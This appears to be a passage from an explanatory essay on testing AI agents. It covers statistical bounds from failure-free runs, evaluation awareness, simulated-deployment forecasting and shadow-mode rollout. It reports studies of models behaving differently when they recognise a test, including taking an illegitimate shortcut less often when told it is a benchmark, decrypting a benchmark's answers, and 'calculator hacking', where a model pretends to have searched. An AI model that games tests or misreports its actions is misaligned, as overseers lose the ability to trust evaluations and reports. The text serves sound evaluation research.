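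DreamTest can be less reliable for conditions the agent hasn't met, which is where a tester needs it most. On parking layouts like those in the log, it gave a failing layout a higher score than a passing one about 82% of the time. This fell to 63% when the agent had to park in spaces it had never used, where guessing would give 50%, but was 81% for unfamiliar starting positions. Like the level choosers, DreamTest searches only the settings that the simulator has. It can't test how the agent parks on ice, for example, because none of the 24 numbers that describe a parking layout represents ice.

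### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

An agent that fails 1 in 1,000 times has just under a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.0497). If an agent passes all 3,000, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million tests. A rate just under 1 in 1,000 may still be too high, because an agent that handles 100,000 requests a day would fail nearly 100 times a day.

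The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 runs in each of 30 mazes, and the agent always does the same thing in the same maze, there are only 30 independent tests and the bound is 9.5%.

The bound's most serious limitation is that it applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If 2% of situations in deployment are of a kind the tests left out, and the agent always fails in them, its failure rate in use is at least 2%, which is twenty times the bound. More tests from the same distribution would never reveal these failures. Averaging also hides where failures are concentrated, so a tester may prefer to report conditional value at risk.

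A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the failure rate, because it doesn't sample situations at the rate they occur. It might be stronger evidence than random testing, since it looks where failures are likely, but this depends on how good the search is. MDPFuzz, an established search method that Xu and colleagues included for comparison, found less than one new parking failure on average in 50 runs, so somebody who used only that method might have thought the parking agent was nearly flawless.

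### When the agent can tell that it is a test

Language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model acts differently as a result, the test has the same fault as the standard T-mazes, because a feature that differs between testing and use, like the floor of the mazes, affects what the agent does. The test must therefore resemble deployment to the agent as well as to the tester.

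*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which was which. For a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real one, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each family of commercial models, the newest version did best. Because the models were asked to make this distinction, Li and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The results also depend on details such as which model produced the transcripts.

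Other researchers have measured how often models mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave models research tasks that offered opportunities for sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models, but say that such evaluation awareness makes this result harder to interpret. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from near zero to almost the level of American models.

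A model may recognize that it is being tested without writing that it does. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model was "significant, and not always verbalized". For a later version, Mythos 5.2, its investigators also examined the model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes their finding that awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

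One test is to change what a model is told about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

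The best comparison so far of how models behave in tests and in real use is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the agent what the test was for changed scores substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect statements, but telling it only that it was in a test had no significant effect. A model that misidentifies the purpose of a test may therefore look less safe than it is. The effect of stating a test's purpose may also explain peralice's result, because the added sentence mentioned behaviour and so hinted at what the test measured.

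Awareness of being tested can distort tests of ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web-search benchmark while taking it and decrypted the answers.

### Tests built from real use

If invented tests look like tests, a developer can start from real conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. After removing identifying information, the company takes a random sample of conversations with an earlier model and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often they will occur after release, and the developer can check the forecast once the model is in use.

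Conversations from simulated deployment look much more natural to a model than traditional tests do. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployment was close to the rate for real conversations.

For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. However, for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The method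 predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they expect to be able to fix.

The method can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. For example, an automatic audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But real conversations only cover situations that users have already produced, and Williams and colleagues say that old conversations may not reveal risks that come with a model's new abilities. The method can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing one.

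Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because an unreleased model could damage real files and accounts. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using old records and a copy of the code the agent was working on. Another model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, chose the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the simulator didn't have the records and code, the figure was 11.6%. The Security Institute's simulated coding sessions were similarly convincing when the tasks came from its own staff's work. The best model it tested could tell them from real sessions only 62% of the time.

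But when the institute used the same realistic software for its sabotage scenarios, models still found them more test-like than real sessions. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because the risks they test for arise in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do. This makes readiness for new situations harder to test, since situations taken from real use are believable but familiar, and the more unusual a situation is, the more reason an agent has to suspect a test. That suspicion matters less if the agent would be just as suspicious of the same situation in deployment.

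Companies can also supply the tasks. *AlphaEval* (2026) turned the real requirements of seven companies into 94 tasks for agents, and the best system averaged 64.41 out of 100. The tasks include the vague instructions and mixed documents of ordinary work, but they too describe what the companies needed when the researchers asked.

The remaining option is to test gradually in deployment itself. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer services, describes a series of test stages. The first stages use fixed data, replays of past events and isolated test systems. Next comes "shadow mode", where the agent watches live incidents but cannot change anything, followed by live use limited to small, reversible actions. The survey's rule is that claims about an agent should not go beyond the most advanced stage at which it has been tested.

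In shadow mode, nobody selects the situations, so the agent may meet some that no tester imagined. However, the tester sees only what the agent would have done, not what would have happened next. A small live trial shows the consequences, but some problems appear only at full scale. For example, ten driverless cars at dark traffic lights would not have produced San Francisco's queue of requests for help.
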